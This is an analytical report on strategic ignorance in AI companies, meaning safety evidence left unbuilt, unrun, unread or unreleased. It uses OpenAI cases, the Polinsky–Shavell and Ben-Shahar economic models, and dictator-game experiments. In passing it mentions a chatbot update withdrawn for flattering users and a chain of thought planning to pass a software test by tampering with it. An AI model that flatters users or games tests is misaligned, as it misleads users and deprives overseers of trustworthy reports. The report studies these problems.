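# Strategic ignorance in AI development and the safety evidence that goes uncollected

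## What strategic ignorance is, and how safety evidence goes missing

Strategic ignorance means choosing not to acquire or keep knowledge because having it would be against one's interests. An artificial intelligence (AI) company that looks for failures in its own product may find facts that reduce sales, oblige it to make changes or help someone sue it, so it may do better by not looking. The problem applies to both developers, which train AI models, and deployers, which use them in a product or an organisation. Some companies are both, such as OpenAI, which trains models and sells access to them through its chatbot, ChatGPT.

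Suppose the safety staff of such a company propose a study of its heaviest users, to learn whether long daily use leaves them lonelier or more dependent on the chatbot. If the study finds no harm, the company can publish a reassuring result. If it finds harm, managers must decide whether to change the product for their most loyal customers, and a lawyer may later ask what they did with the finding. If nobody runs the study, the company can truthfully say it has no evidence of a problem.

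OpenAI faced a version of this choice in 2024 and ran the study. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that a more humanlike voice feature prompted the company's first research into how ChatGPT affected users' emotional well-being. *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), published jointly by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, describes two parallel studies. OpenAI ran an automated analysis of nearly 40 million interactions and surveyed users, while the MIT team ran a four-week randomised trial of ChatGPT use with nearly 1,000 people. Longer daily use was associated with worse outcomes. The trial randomised the type of voice and the type of conversation but let participants choose how long they used ChatGPT, so its results cannot show whether heavy use made people lonelier or lonely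 people used the chatbot more.

The company investigated and published an unwelcome answer, which counts against any claim that AI developers always prefer not to know. However, it investigated about two years after ChatGPT's public release. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) suggests that economic incentives may keep corporate laboratories from conducting or publicising research whose findings could hurt the adoption of their products or invite regulation. An incentive to avoid a fact does not establish that anyone avoided it, and most of the difficulty of the subject lies in showing whether they did.

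### Two senses of the term

Linsey McGoey, a sociologist at the University of Essex, introduced the phrase "strategic ignorance" to her field in 2007. She distinguishes two uses of it. Psychologists and behavioural economists, she told New Humanist, use it to mean a person's avoidance of inconvenient or uncomfortable facts. Someone who leaves an envelope from a medical laboratory unopened is strategically ignorant in this sense.

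Sociologists and historians usually use the term more broadly, as McGoey does. She defines strategic ignorance as the ability to "exploit the unknowns in any environment" to gain or keep power, and applies it to institutions as well as individuals. Her example is Tony Blair, who as British prime minister pressed the attorney general to halt an investigation into bribery at the defence company BAE Systems. Whatever Blair himself knew or suspected, the investigation never produced an official finding. *The logic of strategic ignorance* (McGoey, 2012) draws on the licensing of the antibiotic Ketek to argue that ignorance is an asset that helps organisations command resources and deny liability after a crisis.

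Which sense applies matters in practice. The psychological sense focuses on a person who avoided information, but a company can be ignorant in the sociological sense without any employee doing so, because its budget pays for counting customers and not for following up with the unhappy ones. McGoey's definition also covers facts that an organisation knows and keeps from others, which makes it very broad. *How to study strategic ignorance in organizations* notes that even trade secrets, which the law often protects, would qualify.

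### Neighbouring concepts

Four related ideas are easy to confuse with strategic ignorance, and each would call for different proof.

Manufactured doubt means producing or promoting weak or contrary evidence so that a known risk looks unsettled. Strategic ignorance instead keeps evidence out of the record. A chatbot company with worrying data on its heavy users would be manufacturing doubt if it paid for a two-day trial, too short to detect an effect, and then advertised the null result. *Organised ignorance* points to a body of research on corporations that spend time and money producing and maintaining ignorance.

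Undone science is research that affected people would find useful but that nobody with the means has reason to fund or do. Research can go undone even when no one is avoiding the results. Parents might want to know how a small companionship app affects teenagers over three years, but the app's maker may not stay in business that long, and outside researchers do not have its logs.

Selective disclosure means publishing favourable results and withholding unfavourable ones. OpenAI and MIT reported that ChatGPT's voice feature was associated with better well-being with brief use, but worse outcomes with prolonged daily use. Reporting only the result for brief use would have been selective disclosure.

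Under the legal doctrine of willful blindness, courts treat a person who deliberately avoids confirming a suspected fact as knowing it. Lawyers informally call the jury instruction on this doctrine the "ostrich instruction". In McGoey's example, a jury convicted executives of the energy company Enron although their direct part in the fraud was unclear. She regards the case as fairly isolated. The doctrine is narrower than strategic ignorance because it requires a suspicion, so it would not cover a company that never thought to ask about its heavy users.

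### What developers can measure

In this report, an instrument is anything that would reveal a failure, such as a test, log, monitor, survey, audit or reporting channel. The best-known instruments in AI are evaluations, which come in two main types. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, such as whether it can find and exploit a software flaw. A propensity evaluation tests what a model tends to do, such as how often it praises a bad idea because the user seems to like it. A model can raise concerns on one type of evaluation and not the other, so neither can replace the other.

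Developers report many of these results in a system card, a document on a model's tests and risks that they usually publish at release. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) argues that dependence on a chatbot, or the loss of a skill, builds up over months of interaction, and that fixed tests before release cannot detect it even in principle. Evidence of these effects emerges after the system card is out, and there is no equally standard place to publish it.

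Developers often deploy models internally, for their own staff to use, before releasing them publicly or without ever releasing them. Staff may rely on a model for months to write code or run experiments. During that time, customers cannot report problems with it and journalists cannot test it, so only the developer has whatever evidence of failure exists.

Many models also write out their reasoning before answering, which is called a chain of thought. It can contain signs of problems that don't appear in the answer, such as a plan to pass a software test by tampering with the test. The chain of thought doesn't fully show what produced the answer, but a developer can keep it, scan it or throw it away.

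### Four stages at which evidence is lost

Evidence is unbuilt when no instrument exists to produce it. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users so heavily. The company had no finished test for sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell users what they want to hear. It was working on one, and its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries report. When a method truly doesn't exist, the remedy is research money and time, because an order to run a test that nobody has designed achieves nothing.

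Evidence is unrun when the tool for collecting it exists and nobody uses it. In early 2025 OpenAI's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and, as the law requires, child exploitation material. They were not yet searching for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. A duty to test covers a gap like this because it requires a company to create evidence.

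Unread evidence is collected but never examined, or examined too late. Fortune (2025), reporting on the lawsuit Adam Raine's parents brought after their teenage son's suicide, wrote that OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*, the few people assigned to review millions of ChatGPT messages are falling behind on the disturbing ones. More testing would only add to the backlog. Fixing this requires more staff, and rules on how soon a person must review a warning and who must then act.

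Unreleased evidence is evidence that a company has examined but keeps private. In June 2025, a ChatGPT user described scenes of gun violence over several days. About a dozen OpenAI employees discussed the messages, and some saw them as red flags. Management decided against alerting the police, according to The Decoder's account of Wall Street Journal reporting. Months later, the user became the prime suspect in a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI's employees knew about the messages, so the company was not ignorant in the psychological sense. The remedy in this case would have been a duty to disclose, which would have informed the police.

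A duty to disclose safety evidence covers only evidence that already exists. Without other requirements, it may even lead companies to collect less of it, because a company that must hand over whatever it finds has another reason not to look.

### Innocent explanations

Safety measurements may be missing for reasons other than strategy, most obviously a lack of money or staff. Trials need participants, ethics review and months of staff time, and an engineer who builds a distress monitor has less time for other safeguards. *The Watchtower Imperative* cites figures that put the share of organisations monitoring their deployed AI systems for accuracy, drift and misuse at under half, and at only 9% among small firms. The much lower rate among small firms fits a shortage of money and staff better than a fear of the findings.

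But claims about cost can be checked. In *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026), the philosopher Benjamin Lange proposes that reviewers with no commercial tie to the developer should see its monitoring systems and cost models, and should have the authority to publish what they find. In his view, a developer that calls monitoring infeasible but never submits to such a review has not shown that its inaction was reasonable.

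Testing methods may also be immature. OpenAI, describing its work on sensitive conversations, says that recognizing risk that only becomes clear over time is a difficult, long-term challenge, because the signals can be subtle and spread across many messages. In its study with MIT, emotional use of ChatGPT was concentrated in a small group, so averages over all users could hide it, and the automated classifiers that looked for it were imperfect. Testers also look for the failures they can imagine, and *The Watchtower Imperative* observes that internal testing teams consist mostly of adult technical professionals.

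Privacy is a serious objection to some instruments. A developer must observe users more closely to detect a decline they cannot see in themselves, and Lange grants that this is a form of power over them. But the objection is weaker against instruments that return only totals. OpenAI's analysis of 40 million interactions used automated classifiers, with no human reader, and kept none of the conversation text. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports a privacy-preserving search of 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week of December 2025. It found that the user's grasp of reality had actually become distorted in about 0.048% of them. OpenAI has also let people read chats for other purposes. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reported from leaked documents that people read ChatGPT users' prompts to improve the company's models, and that those chats can include sensitive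 personal information. A company that accepts such reading to improve its products needs a further reason to refuse a less intrusive method for safety.

The last innocent explanation is that running a test or publishing its results can be dangerous. To learn whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, testers have to try to get that help, and a full account of how they succeeded would be useful to others. This danger can justify secrecy about weapons and hacking, but it doesn't explain missing evidence about whether heavy users are lonely.

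### Signs that favour the strategic explanation

Strategy is the more likely explanation for a missing measurement when the measurement is cheap, others have asked for it, the company makes comparable measurements that tend to come out in its favour, and knowing the answer would trigger a duty. OpenAI's failure to search for distressed users before mid-2025 is a useful test case for these observable signs.

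The measurement seems to have been affordable. After August 2025 an OpenAI team analysed a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07% of users, or 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. So the company could produce a figure within months of deciding it wanted one. Outside researchers have run a harder study with less access. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 ChatGPT users who were willing to give up AI assistants for $40 a week, and randomly assigned them to abstain for two weeks or for a single day. Even if all 625 had received that sum for both weeks, the payments would have totalled $50,000, excluding salaries and software.

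The result also shows why a developer could not have known the answer in advance. Two weeks without AI reduced loneliness by about a tenth of a standard deviation, a small effect, and produced no significant change in emotional state or wider well-being. People who used ChatGPT for more hours a day did not gain more from stopping, though people with older accounts did.

There is less evidence about requests from others. In 2020 Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested the company's model with questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. It sometimes responded with disturbing, detailed guidance. Her findings gave the company a warning, which falls a little short of a request to survey its users.

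OpenAI did make comparable measurements. From early 2023 it tracked how often people used ChatGPT by the hour, day, week and month, and by April 2025 the rate at which they returned had become an important yardstick. This comparison carries limited weight, because counting visits is far easier than recognising despair. The Raine family's complaint offers a closer comparison. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, it alleges that OpenAI could identify and stop dangerous conversations, and that the company used this technology to block requests for copyrighted material but not for conversations about self-harm. Both tasks depend on interpreting what a user has written, so if the allegation is true, it is hard to explain the difference by method alone.

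Knowing about a danger increases a company's legal exposure. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) accuses OpenAI of pursuing growth "despite knowing the danger of ChatGPT", and the Raine case rests partly on flags that OpenAI's own systems produced. But ignorance doesn't fully protect a company. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed on behalf of a man who survived a suicide attempt, alleges that the company "understood, or should have understood" that lonely and distressed people would be especially likely to form attachments to the chatbot. Lange goes further, arguing that once users have come to rely on a developer, it owes them a duty to find out, so that "the not-knowing is itself the violation", whether or not anyone came to harm. If courts took that view, companies would gain less from not looking.

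Together, such signs can support an inference about motive, but they do not prove one. The secrecy that makes strategic ignorance useful also makes it hard to study, since people who are suppressing knowledge are unlikely to discuss it with researchers. McGoey concedes that nobody knows how often it works, because the most successful cases never come to light. A gap in the record therefore cannot establish whether a company deliberately avoided knowledge.

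The aftermath of OpenAI's heavy-user study illustrates the difficulty. The company's safety researchers had the idea of nudging people in marathon sessions to take a break, but were unsure how hard to press the product team. According to three employees, some people at the company thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that the idea lapsed until reports of severe effects on some users revived it months later. The objection may have been sincere, since the study came with a caution against generalising from it. But it also spared the company from interrupting its most frequent customers, and someone who objected for that reason could have said the same thing.

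## Economic models of when a company gains by not testing

Economists have long studied whether a seller who knows something bad about a product can profit by keeping quiet. In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of an argument that implies the seller can't. Economists call the process it describes unraveling.

Suppose five companies sell similar chatbots, which harm 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 users in every thousand, respectively. Each company knows its own rate and can prove it, and buyers know this. If all five stay silent, buyers expect the average rate of 3 from each. The companies with rates of 1 and 2 can win customers by publishing, so they do. Buyers now expect an average of 4 from the remaining three, so the company with a rate of 3 publishes too. The last two average 4.5, so the company with a rate of 4 publishes, and buyers can infer the fifth company's rate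 from its silence. All five rates become known without a law requiring disclosure.

The argument holds only if buyers are certain that every company has measured its rate. If there are also five companies that have never measured theirs, and buyers expect a rate of 3 from each, the companies with rates of 1, 2 and 3 still publish. But buyers would now expect an average rate of about 3.4 from the seven silent companies, so the company with a rate of 4 would lose customers by publishing, and the unraveling stops.

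In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) base their analysis on the assumption that a firm that has never tested can't prove it, even if it wants to, because no auditor it hired could establish that a result doesn't exist. Firms with bad results can therefore "ride on the coattails" of firms that have no results. Polinsky and Shavell consider the state better able to find out whether a firm has tested, since it can issue subpoenas and make people testify under oath.

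### Voluntary and mandatory disclosure

Polinsky and Shavell imagine many firms, each selling a different product. Each product has an expected harm, h, which its maker doesn't know. The maker can learn h exactly by paying for a test, whose cost, k, varies from firm to firm. A firm that has tested can prove its result to buyers. Buyers know how harm varies across products but can't see which firms have tested. They buy a product if it is worth at least its price plus the harm they expect to suffer. Polinsky and Shavell first assume that no firm is liable for harm.

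Under mandatory disclosure, a firm that tests must publish the result. Buyers therefore assume that a firm that publishes nothing has not tested, and they expect average harm, E(h), from it. If π(h) is the firm's profit when buyers believe the harm is h, a test is worth E(π(h)) − π(E(h)), the average profit over all possible results minus the profit at average harm.

Under voluntary disclosure, firms publish good results and hide bad ones. Buyers expect more than average harm from a silent firm because some silent firms are hiding bad results. Polinsky and Shavell call this expected harm given non-disclosure E(h | N). A firm publishes only if its result shows less harm than E(h | N). A test is therefore worth the extra profit from a publishable result, multiplied by the chance of getting one.

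A duty to disclose test results makes testing less attractive because the firm can no longer hide a bad result and because buyers become less suspicious of firms that have not tested. Earlier economists had noticed that firms test more when they may withhold the results. Polinsky and Shavell add that the extra testing can leave society better off, even though firms conceal unfavorable results.

### A worked example

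Suppose buyers' values for a product are spread evenly between 0 and 1, production is free, and harm is either 0 or 0.4 with equal chance. If buyers expect harm h, the share who buy at price p is 1 − p − h. The most profitable price is (1 − h)/2, which yields a profit of ((1 − h)/2)². Testing costs 0.03 for half the firms and is prohibitively expensive for the rest.

If firms must disclose their test results, a firm that tests earns 0.25 after a good result and 0.09 after a bad one, or 0.17 on average. A firm that does not test earns 0.16, because buyers expect a harm of 0.2. Testing raises average earnings by 0.01 but costs 0.03, so no firm tests.

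Without the duty, suppose all the firms with cheap tests run them. Half of those firms find no harm and say so. The other three-quarters of all firms stay silent; two-thirds of these never tested, and one-third are hiding a harm of 0.4. Buyers therefore expect a harm of (2/3 × 0.2) + (1/3 × 0.4), or about 0.267, from a silent firm, which earns about 0.134. Testing gives a firm an even chance of earning 0.25 instead of 0.134, which is worth about 0.058. This exceeds the 0.03 cost of a cheap test, so the firms with cheap tests do run them, as assumed.

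| | Mandatory disclosure | Voluntary disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Profit after a good result | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Profit after a bad result | 0.09 | 0.134 |
| Average profit with a test, before its cost | 0.17 | 0.192 |
| Profit without a test | 0.16 | 0.134 |
| Value of a test to the firm | 0.01 | 0.058 |
| Firms that test at a cost of 0.03 | None | Half |
| Social welfare per firm | 0.24 | 0.23 |

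The test's value rises by about 0.022 because firms can hide bad news, and by about another 0.026 because firms without a result now face suspicion.

The last row of the table is the value buyers get from the product, minus the harm they suffer and the cost of testing. It is slightly lower under voluntary disclosure, although more firms test. Even if buyers learned every result and paid no more than the cost of production, knowing the harm would be worth 0.02 per firm to society, less than the 0.03 the test costs. Firms still pay for the test to clear themselves of suspicion. So a missing test is not always a loss to society, and anyone who objects to one has to show that the result would have been worth the cost.

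### When each rule does better

Polinsky and Shavell construct one case in which mandatory disclosure of test results produces higher welfare and another in which voluntary disclosure does. In both, nine buyers in ten value the product at 5 and the tenth values it at 7, harm is either 4 or 6, and a test costs 0.2 for half the firms and 1 for the rest. If four products in five have the lower harm, the same firms test under either rule. Welfare is then 0.79 under mandatory disclosure and 0.70 under voluntary disclosure, because the mandatory rule also tells buyers when a test finds the higher harm.

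The ranking changes if only one product in four has the lower harm. Average harm is then 5.5, and most buyers avoid an untested product. Under mandatory disclosure, a test is worth 0.175 to a firm, just under the lowest cost of testing, so no firm tests and welfare is 0.15. Under voluntary disclosure, a test is worth 0.218, so firms with cheap tests run them. Some find that their product is safe enough for the buyers who avoid untested ones, and welfare rises to 0.163.

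Secrecy therefore helps most when buyers avoid a product that may be better than they fear. A chatbot that hundreds of millions of people already use without having seen any long-term study of it looks more like the case where mandatory disclosure works better. This comparison is rough, and Polinsky and Shavell say they found no simple condition for predicting which rule is better.

They also suggest that a duty to disclose works best alongside a duty to test. If the government could perfectly regulate how much firms find out, it should require them to disclose what they find, since disclosure could no longer discourage testing.

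Regulators don't know enough to specify the right tests. Polinsky and Shavell give examples from American safety rules. Bicycle makers must test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and they don't have to test how long the brake cables last. Mattress makers must expose a mattress to a flame for 30 minutes but don't have to check whether the smoke is poisonous. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, also attributes the shortcomings of safety regulation to what regulators don't know. An AI regulator would have the same problem with a model that developers update every few weeks.

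### What liability changes

Liability gives a firm a reason to care about harm even when buyers can't see it. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, distinguishes two basic rules. Under strict liability, an injurer pays for any harm it causes, while under negligence it pays only if it took less care than courts require. Negligence is the more common rule, and strict liability mainly covers especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives.

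Making firms liable for negligence changes little in Polinsky and Shavell's model. Firms take exactly the care the courts require, so they never have to pay damages, and buyers still bear the remaining harm. Firms therefore have the same reasons to test or not to test as they would without liability, and either mandatory or voluntary disclosure may be better.

Under strict liability, buyers expect full compensation and stop caring how risky the product is, so a disclosure requirement makes no difference. The firm still wants to know the risk, because it will pay for the harm and can set its price accordingly. In the worked example, a test would again be worth 0.01 to the firm, because its costs would rise by the 0.4 that buyers would otherwise have subtracted from what they were willing to pay, leaving profits the same. The firm would therefore not run a test costing 0.03 under strict liability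 either.

Two features limit what this model can explain. Firms choose their level of care before they learn the harm, so a test can change a product's price but not the product itself. A test also always has some positive value to the firm, even when the firm must publish the result. Polinsky and Shavell prove this by showing that an informed firm could earn as much on average as an uninformed one by adjusting its price to keep sales steady, and could earn more by choosing the best price for each result. A firm in their model would therefore accept any free test. It may test too little, but the model cannot explain strategic ignorance, which requires that the firm have a reason to avoid knowing.

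### Harm to people who are not customers

A company can profit from not testing when knowing about a problem would oblige it to act. The clearest case is harm to third parties, which buyers ignore because they don't suffer it. A company that buys an AI system to write its emails has little reason to pay more for a version that refuses to help fraudsters.

Suppose a test for a fault costs 1 and has a 30% chance of finding it. If the developer finds the fault, it must spend 20 to fix it, but if it doesn't test, it owes nothing. Testing therefore costs the developer an average of 1 + (0.3 × 20), or 7, and brings in no extra sales.

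The price of the test is only 1 of the 7 the developer expects to lose by testing. If a charity or a government paid for the test, the developer would still expect to lose 6 from knowing the result, so it would still decline. Free information normally can't hurt someone who makes a decision alone, because they can ignore it, but the developer can't ignore this result because its duty begins once it knows.

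A penalty for not testing works only if its size times the chance of detection exceeds 7. If the authorities catch half of all offenders, the penalty must be above 14. If they catch one in ten, it must be above 70. It may be easier to raise the chance of detection, for instance by requiring every developer to file a record of the test, than to raise the penalty.

The penalty can also lead a developer to run a bad test. A weak test that costs 1 and finds the fault only 5% of the time has an expected cost to the developer of 2. If that test satisfies the rule, a developer facing a large fine will choose it over the version that costs 7. So the authorities have to judge the quality of a test as well as check that someone ran it, which is again the problem of the bicycle brakes.

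Strict liability could replace the penalty. If an unfixed fault would do 100 of damage to strangers, a developer that doesn't test expects to pay 30, so spending 7 to find and fix faults saves money. But this holds only if victims can trace the harm to the developer and win their claims. If they recover less than about 23% of their losses, the expected bill falls below 7 and not testing is cheaper again. Not testing is also cheaper for a small company that could pay no more than 20 before going bankrupt, since its expected bill is only 6. Economists call this inability to pay the judgment-proof problem.

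### How courts treat a company that did not know

Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, found that strict liability leads injurers to acquire the right amount of information, because they bear the whole cost of an accident whether or not they looked into the risk. Under negligence, the outcome depends on how a court treats someone who did not know about the risk. *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014) sets out Shavell's results and extends them to people who can buy insurance.

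One version of the negligence rule, which Shavell calls "complete" negligence, makes finding out about a risk part of the duty of care, so a court holds an uninformed injurer liable no matter how many precautions it took. Lange proposes something similar for developers whose users have come to rely on them. A court could instead hold everyone to the precautions that an informed person would have taken. An uninformed company could then escape liability only by taking the precautions that the highest possible risk would require.

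A negligence rule can reward ignorance if it judges a company's precautions only by what the company actually knew. Suppose suitable precautions cost 2 for a product known to be safe, 12 for one known to be dangerous, and 5 for one whose maker doesn't know. If safe and dangerous products are equally common, an informed company spends 7 on average and an uninformed one spends 5. Neither is negligent, so the victims bear whatever harm remains. The company therefore saves 2 by not testing, even if testing is free. The result reverses if precautions for a dangerous product cost only 6, because an informed company then spends 4 on average and gains by testing.

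Any rule that depends on what a company knew or could have known requires a court to establish facts about the company's inner workings. Shavell's 2005 survey notes that courts can't include anything they can't observe in the standard of care, so under a negligence rule people will neglect whatever is left out. A decision not to commission a study, for example, is hard for courts to observe because it may leave no document. Strict liability avoids this problem because the court needs to observe only the harm.

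Insurance can weaken the incentive to find out whether an activity is dangerous, even under strict liability. Bajtelsmit and Thistle consider risk-averse people who can buy full insurance at a fair price. Finding out whether their activity is safe or dangerous before they insure exposes them to a gamble over what insurance and precautions will cost. If they remain uninformed, they pay a premium based on average danger and avoid the gamble. They are better off not finding out when better-targeted precautions would help them less than the gamble would hurt them.

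Insurers could prevent this by designing policies differently. In Bajtelsmit and Thistle's solution, everyone pays the same premium, and people who discover that their activity is dangerous get a rebate for the extra precautions they take. This removes the gamble and makes it worthwhile to learn how dangerous the activity is. The solution works only if insurers can check how careful their customers are. Insurers of AI products would have to judge safeguards that developers themselves find hard to evaluate.

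### Why a company may not want to confirm a suspicion

The incentive to test can weaken further once a product is in use. Ben-Shahar (2005), in *How Liability Distorts Incentives of Manufacturers to Recall Products*, considers a manufacturer that begins to suspect that a product it already sells is unsafe. It can recall the product, carry on, or pay for a study to find out. He argues that a recall works as a public confession, which alerts past customers and their lawyers and may even persuade courts to blame the product for injuries that had other causes.

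In a numerical example of his argument, further sales would bring in 3.5, and there is an even chance that the product is harmful. If it is, past customers have suffered injuries of 10 and future customers will suffer another 10. The product causes 80% of those injuries. Courts hold the manufacturer liable for that 80% if there is no recall, but after a recall every injured customer sues and wins.

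A recall would be better for society, because further sales are worth 3.5 and would cause expected harm of 4. But the manufacturer keeps selling because it expects to lose less that way. If it keeps selling, it earns 3.5 and expects to pay 8 in damages, a net loss of 4.5. If it recalls the product, it expects to pay 5 to past customers alone.

The manufacturer also has too little incentive to run a study. A definitive answer would be worth 1.75 to society but only 1.25 to the manufacturer, so it would turn down a study that costs 1.5. The problem grows with the number of past customers. If past injuries were three times as large, the manufacturer would lose 28.5 by selling a product it knew to be harmful and 30 by recalling it. It would keep selling even with proof of harm, so the study would be worth nothing to it.

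Ben-Shahar assumes that courts can't verify what a manufacturer privately learned, so in his model a study's results never leave the manufacturer worse off. In a real lawsuit, internal documents may reveal what it learned. If proof of harm forced the manufacturer to recall the product, the study in the last example would carry a 50% chance of a 1.5 loss, and the manufacturer would do better to refuse the study even if it were free.

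His main real-world evidence is the surge of lawsuits after drug recalls. Before Bayer withdrew its cholesterol drug Baycol, nobody had sued over it, although the label already carried a warning. Within a year of the withdrawal, people had filed close to 15,000 suits. The figures support his assumption that a recall invites litigation, but they don't show how many of those claims were unfounded. People who had been injured without knowing the cause had good reason to sue once they learned it.

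Ben-Shahar concludes that liability for risks discovered after a sale can discourage safety research, though courts have sometimes reasoned that it encourages it. He also concludes that courts should reduce a manufacturer's liability after a recall. One existing tool is Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, which stops plaintiffs from using later safety measures as proof of fault. He also considers shielding manufacturers from liability for products that a regulator had approved, if they were sold before the new information arrived. He is wary of punitive damages for delay, because courts would have to determine what the manufacturer knew and when.

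Ben-Shahar acknowledges that under these remedies, injured customers in his model would lose more in compensation than they gained from the reduction in harm, although he argues that lower prices and more useful products would partly make up for it. The remedies also fit some AI products better than others. OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users within days, before many people had used it for long. In Ben-Shahar's model, withdrawal is easiest at that stage. But a company can also restore an earlier version of an online chatbot far more cheaply than it can collect pills from pharmacies, so the quick withdrawal may have had nothing to do with liability.

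### Reasons to test anyway

Companies test their products constantly, and the same models help explain why. Testing shows engineers what to improve. It can also reveal a fault before release, when the company has no past customers to compensate and can fix the problem without admitting it to anyone. In that case, the distortion that Ben-Shahar describes disappears.

A good result can also win customers. In the third-party example, knowing the result costs the developer 7 on average, and the test has a 70% chance of finding nothing wrong. If a clean result brings in more than 10 of extra profit, the developer gains by testing even though it may have to make the repair. The developer also gains by testing if an undetected fault would eventually cost it more than about 23 in refunds, lost contracts or emergency repairs.

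Firms may also want buyers to know about a danger so that buyers can avoid it. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a drug that is safer when taken with food. If a firm is strictly liable for accidents unless the customer was careless, it may disclose even bad news of this kind, because well-informed customers have fewer accidents. An AI developer might similarly gain by finding out which tasks its model does badly and telling customers to check its work on them.

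Some firms may test too much. Polinsky and Shavell describe a case in which a test result is worth 0.22 to the firm but only 0.18 to society, because knowing the harm lets the firm charge its most eager customers more. Bajtelsmit and Thistle report an argument by Louis Kaplow and Shavell that a negligence rule can encourage companies to investigate too much, since a company that learns the required standard and meets it escapes liability.

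Companies may also skip tests when they don't fear the results. Hemel (2016) points out in *Tort Law as a Public Good* that even an industry of entirely rational firms and customers may fail to adopt a worthwhile precaution, because no single firm gains enough from finding out whether it is worthwhile. If one developer pays for a three-year study of how chatbots affect teenagers, its competitors can read the results for free, so each may wait for another to go first. Public funding would solve this kind of undone science, but it would not help when a company expects to lose money from the result of a test that is already free.

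### Which tests the models predict

The models predict that companies will run tests when a good result would attract customers, and skip tests when a bad result would create duties. A developer has reason to run a coding benchmark because a high score attracts customers, while a low score creates no duties and can be left unpublished while the developer tries again. The developer has much less reason to study whether its chatbot isolates its heaviest users, because few customers choose a chatbot on that basis and a bad result would create duties.

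Many tests can produce results that both hurt and help the developer. If a developer learns that its model can break into computer networks, it may have to restrict access, but it has also learned something that security firms will pay for. Under these economic models, the developer is more willing to run this test than one for a fault that interests no customer, even if the two cost the same.

Strategic avoidance and the innocent explanations predict different gaps in testing. If money is the obstacle, companies should run cheap tests and skip expensive ones, whatever the results might lead to. If methods are immature, a gap should close soon after someone publishes a usable method. Strategic avoidance predicts that some cheap tests with established methods will stay undone, and that companies will be less willing to confirm a suspicion as their number of past users grows. OpenAI's published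 study of its heavy users is a counterexample to a strict version of this prediction.

Offering a company a free test would further separate the explanations. A company that lacks only money should accept if outsiders pay for the work and supply the staff. One that refuses may still have privacy or trade secrets to protect, so the offer would also have to address those, for example by letting outsiders run the test on the company's own computers and take away only aggregate results. If the company still refused, cost and confidentiality would no longer explain why, and a more likely reason would be that it wanted to avoid duties the result might create.

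## Laboratory experiments on people who choose not to know

Psychologists and economists have offered thousands of people free information that might make them feel obliged to give up money, and many decline it. Because the experimenters control who knows what, they can compare people who were given the information with people who could avoid it. Company records rarely allow this comparison.

### The moral wiggle room experiment

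*Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007) introduced the design that most later studies use. It is a version of the dictator game, in which one player (the dictator) decides what both players earn and the other (the receiver) has no say. The experimenter pairs strangers at random, keeps them anonymous and has them play once for real money.

One group of dictators saw what each option paid both players. Option A paid the dictator $6 and the receiver $1, while option B paid each of them $5. Spiekermann (2013) reports in *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* that 74% of this group chose B, giving up $1 so that a stranger could have $4 more.

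For a second group, the experimenter adds another payoff table, with the receiver's two payments swapped, and picks one of the tables at random.

| Dictator's choice | If interests conflict | If interests align |
|---|---|---|
| A | Dictator $6, receiver $1 | Dictator $6, receiver $5 |
| B | Dictator $5, receiver $5 | Dictator $5, receiver $1 |

These dictators know the two tables are equally likely. They can see their own payments but not the receiver's. They can click a button to reveal which table applies, at no charge, or choose without clicking. In the experiment, 44% never clicked, and 86% of those took option A. When interests conflicted, only 37% of dictators chose the fair option, half the rate among those who had the information from the start.

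A dictator who clicks and then chooses the best option for the receiver earns $5.50 on average, and the receiver gets $5. A dictator who takes the $6 without looking leaves the receiver with $3 on average. Clicking therefore costs the dictator 50 cents and gives the receiver $2 more, the same rate that most people accepted when they could see all the payoffs.

Dana and his colleagues conclude that many people in the first group were fair mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, to themselves or to others. Spiekermann mentions a more charitable reading, that some people may sincerely believe fairness requires a sacrifice only when they are certain it will help.

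The result might also have come from the button, since clicking it takes a little time and effort, and people tend to judge harmful inaction less harshly than harmful action. Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room: Illusory preference for fairness?*, replaced it with two folders, only one of which revealed the receiver's payments. Every dictator had to open one, and sealed envelopes kept even the experimenters from knowing who chose what. About half (53%) opened the folder without that information. When interests conflicted, 22% chose fairly, compared with 78% of dictators who had full information. Only 54 students took part, half of them as receivers, so these percentages are imprecise.

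### How well the result holds up

*Ignorance by Choice* (Vu, Soraperra, Leib and colleagues, 2023) is a meta-analysis of such experiments, covering 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants and 56 treatment effects. In these experiments, 40% of participants avoided information they could easily have had. Altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when participants could avoid the information than when the experimenters provided it. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Linh Vu gives the two rates as 39% and 55%.

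Later work has extended the finding beyond the usual student samples. In *Reluctant altruism*, Vu and Molho (2025) report an average gap of 20 points in an experiment with 7,978 people in 20 countries.

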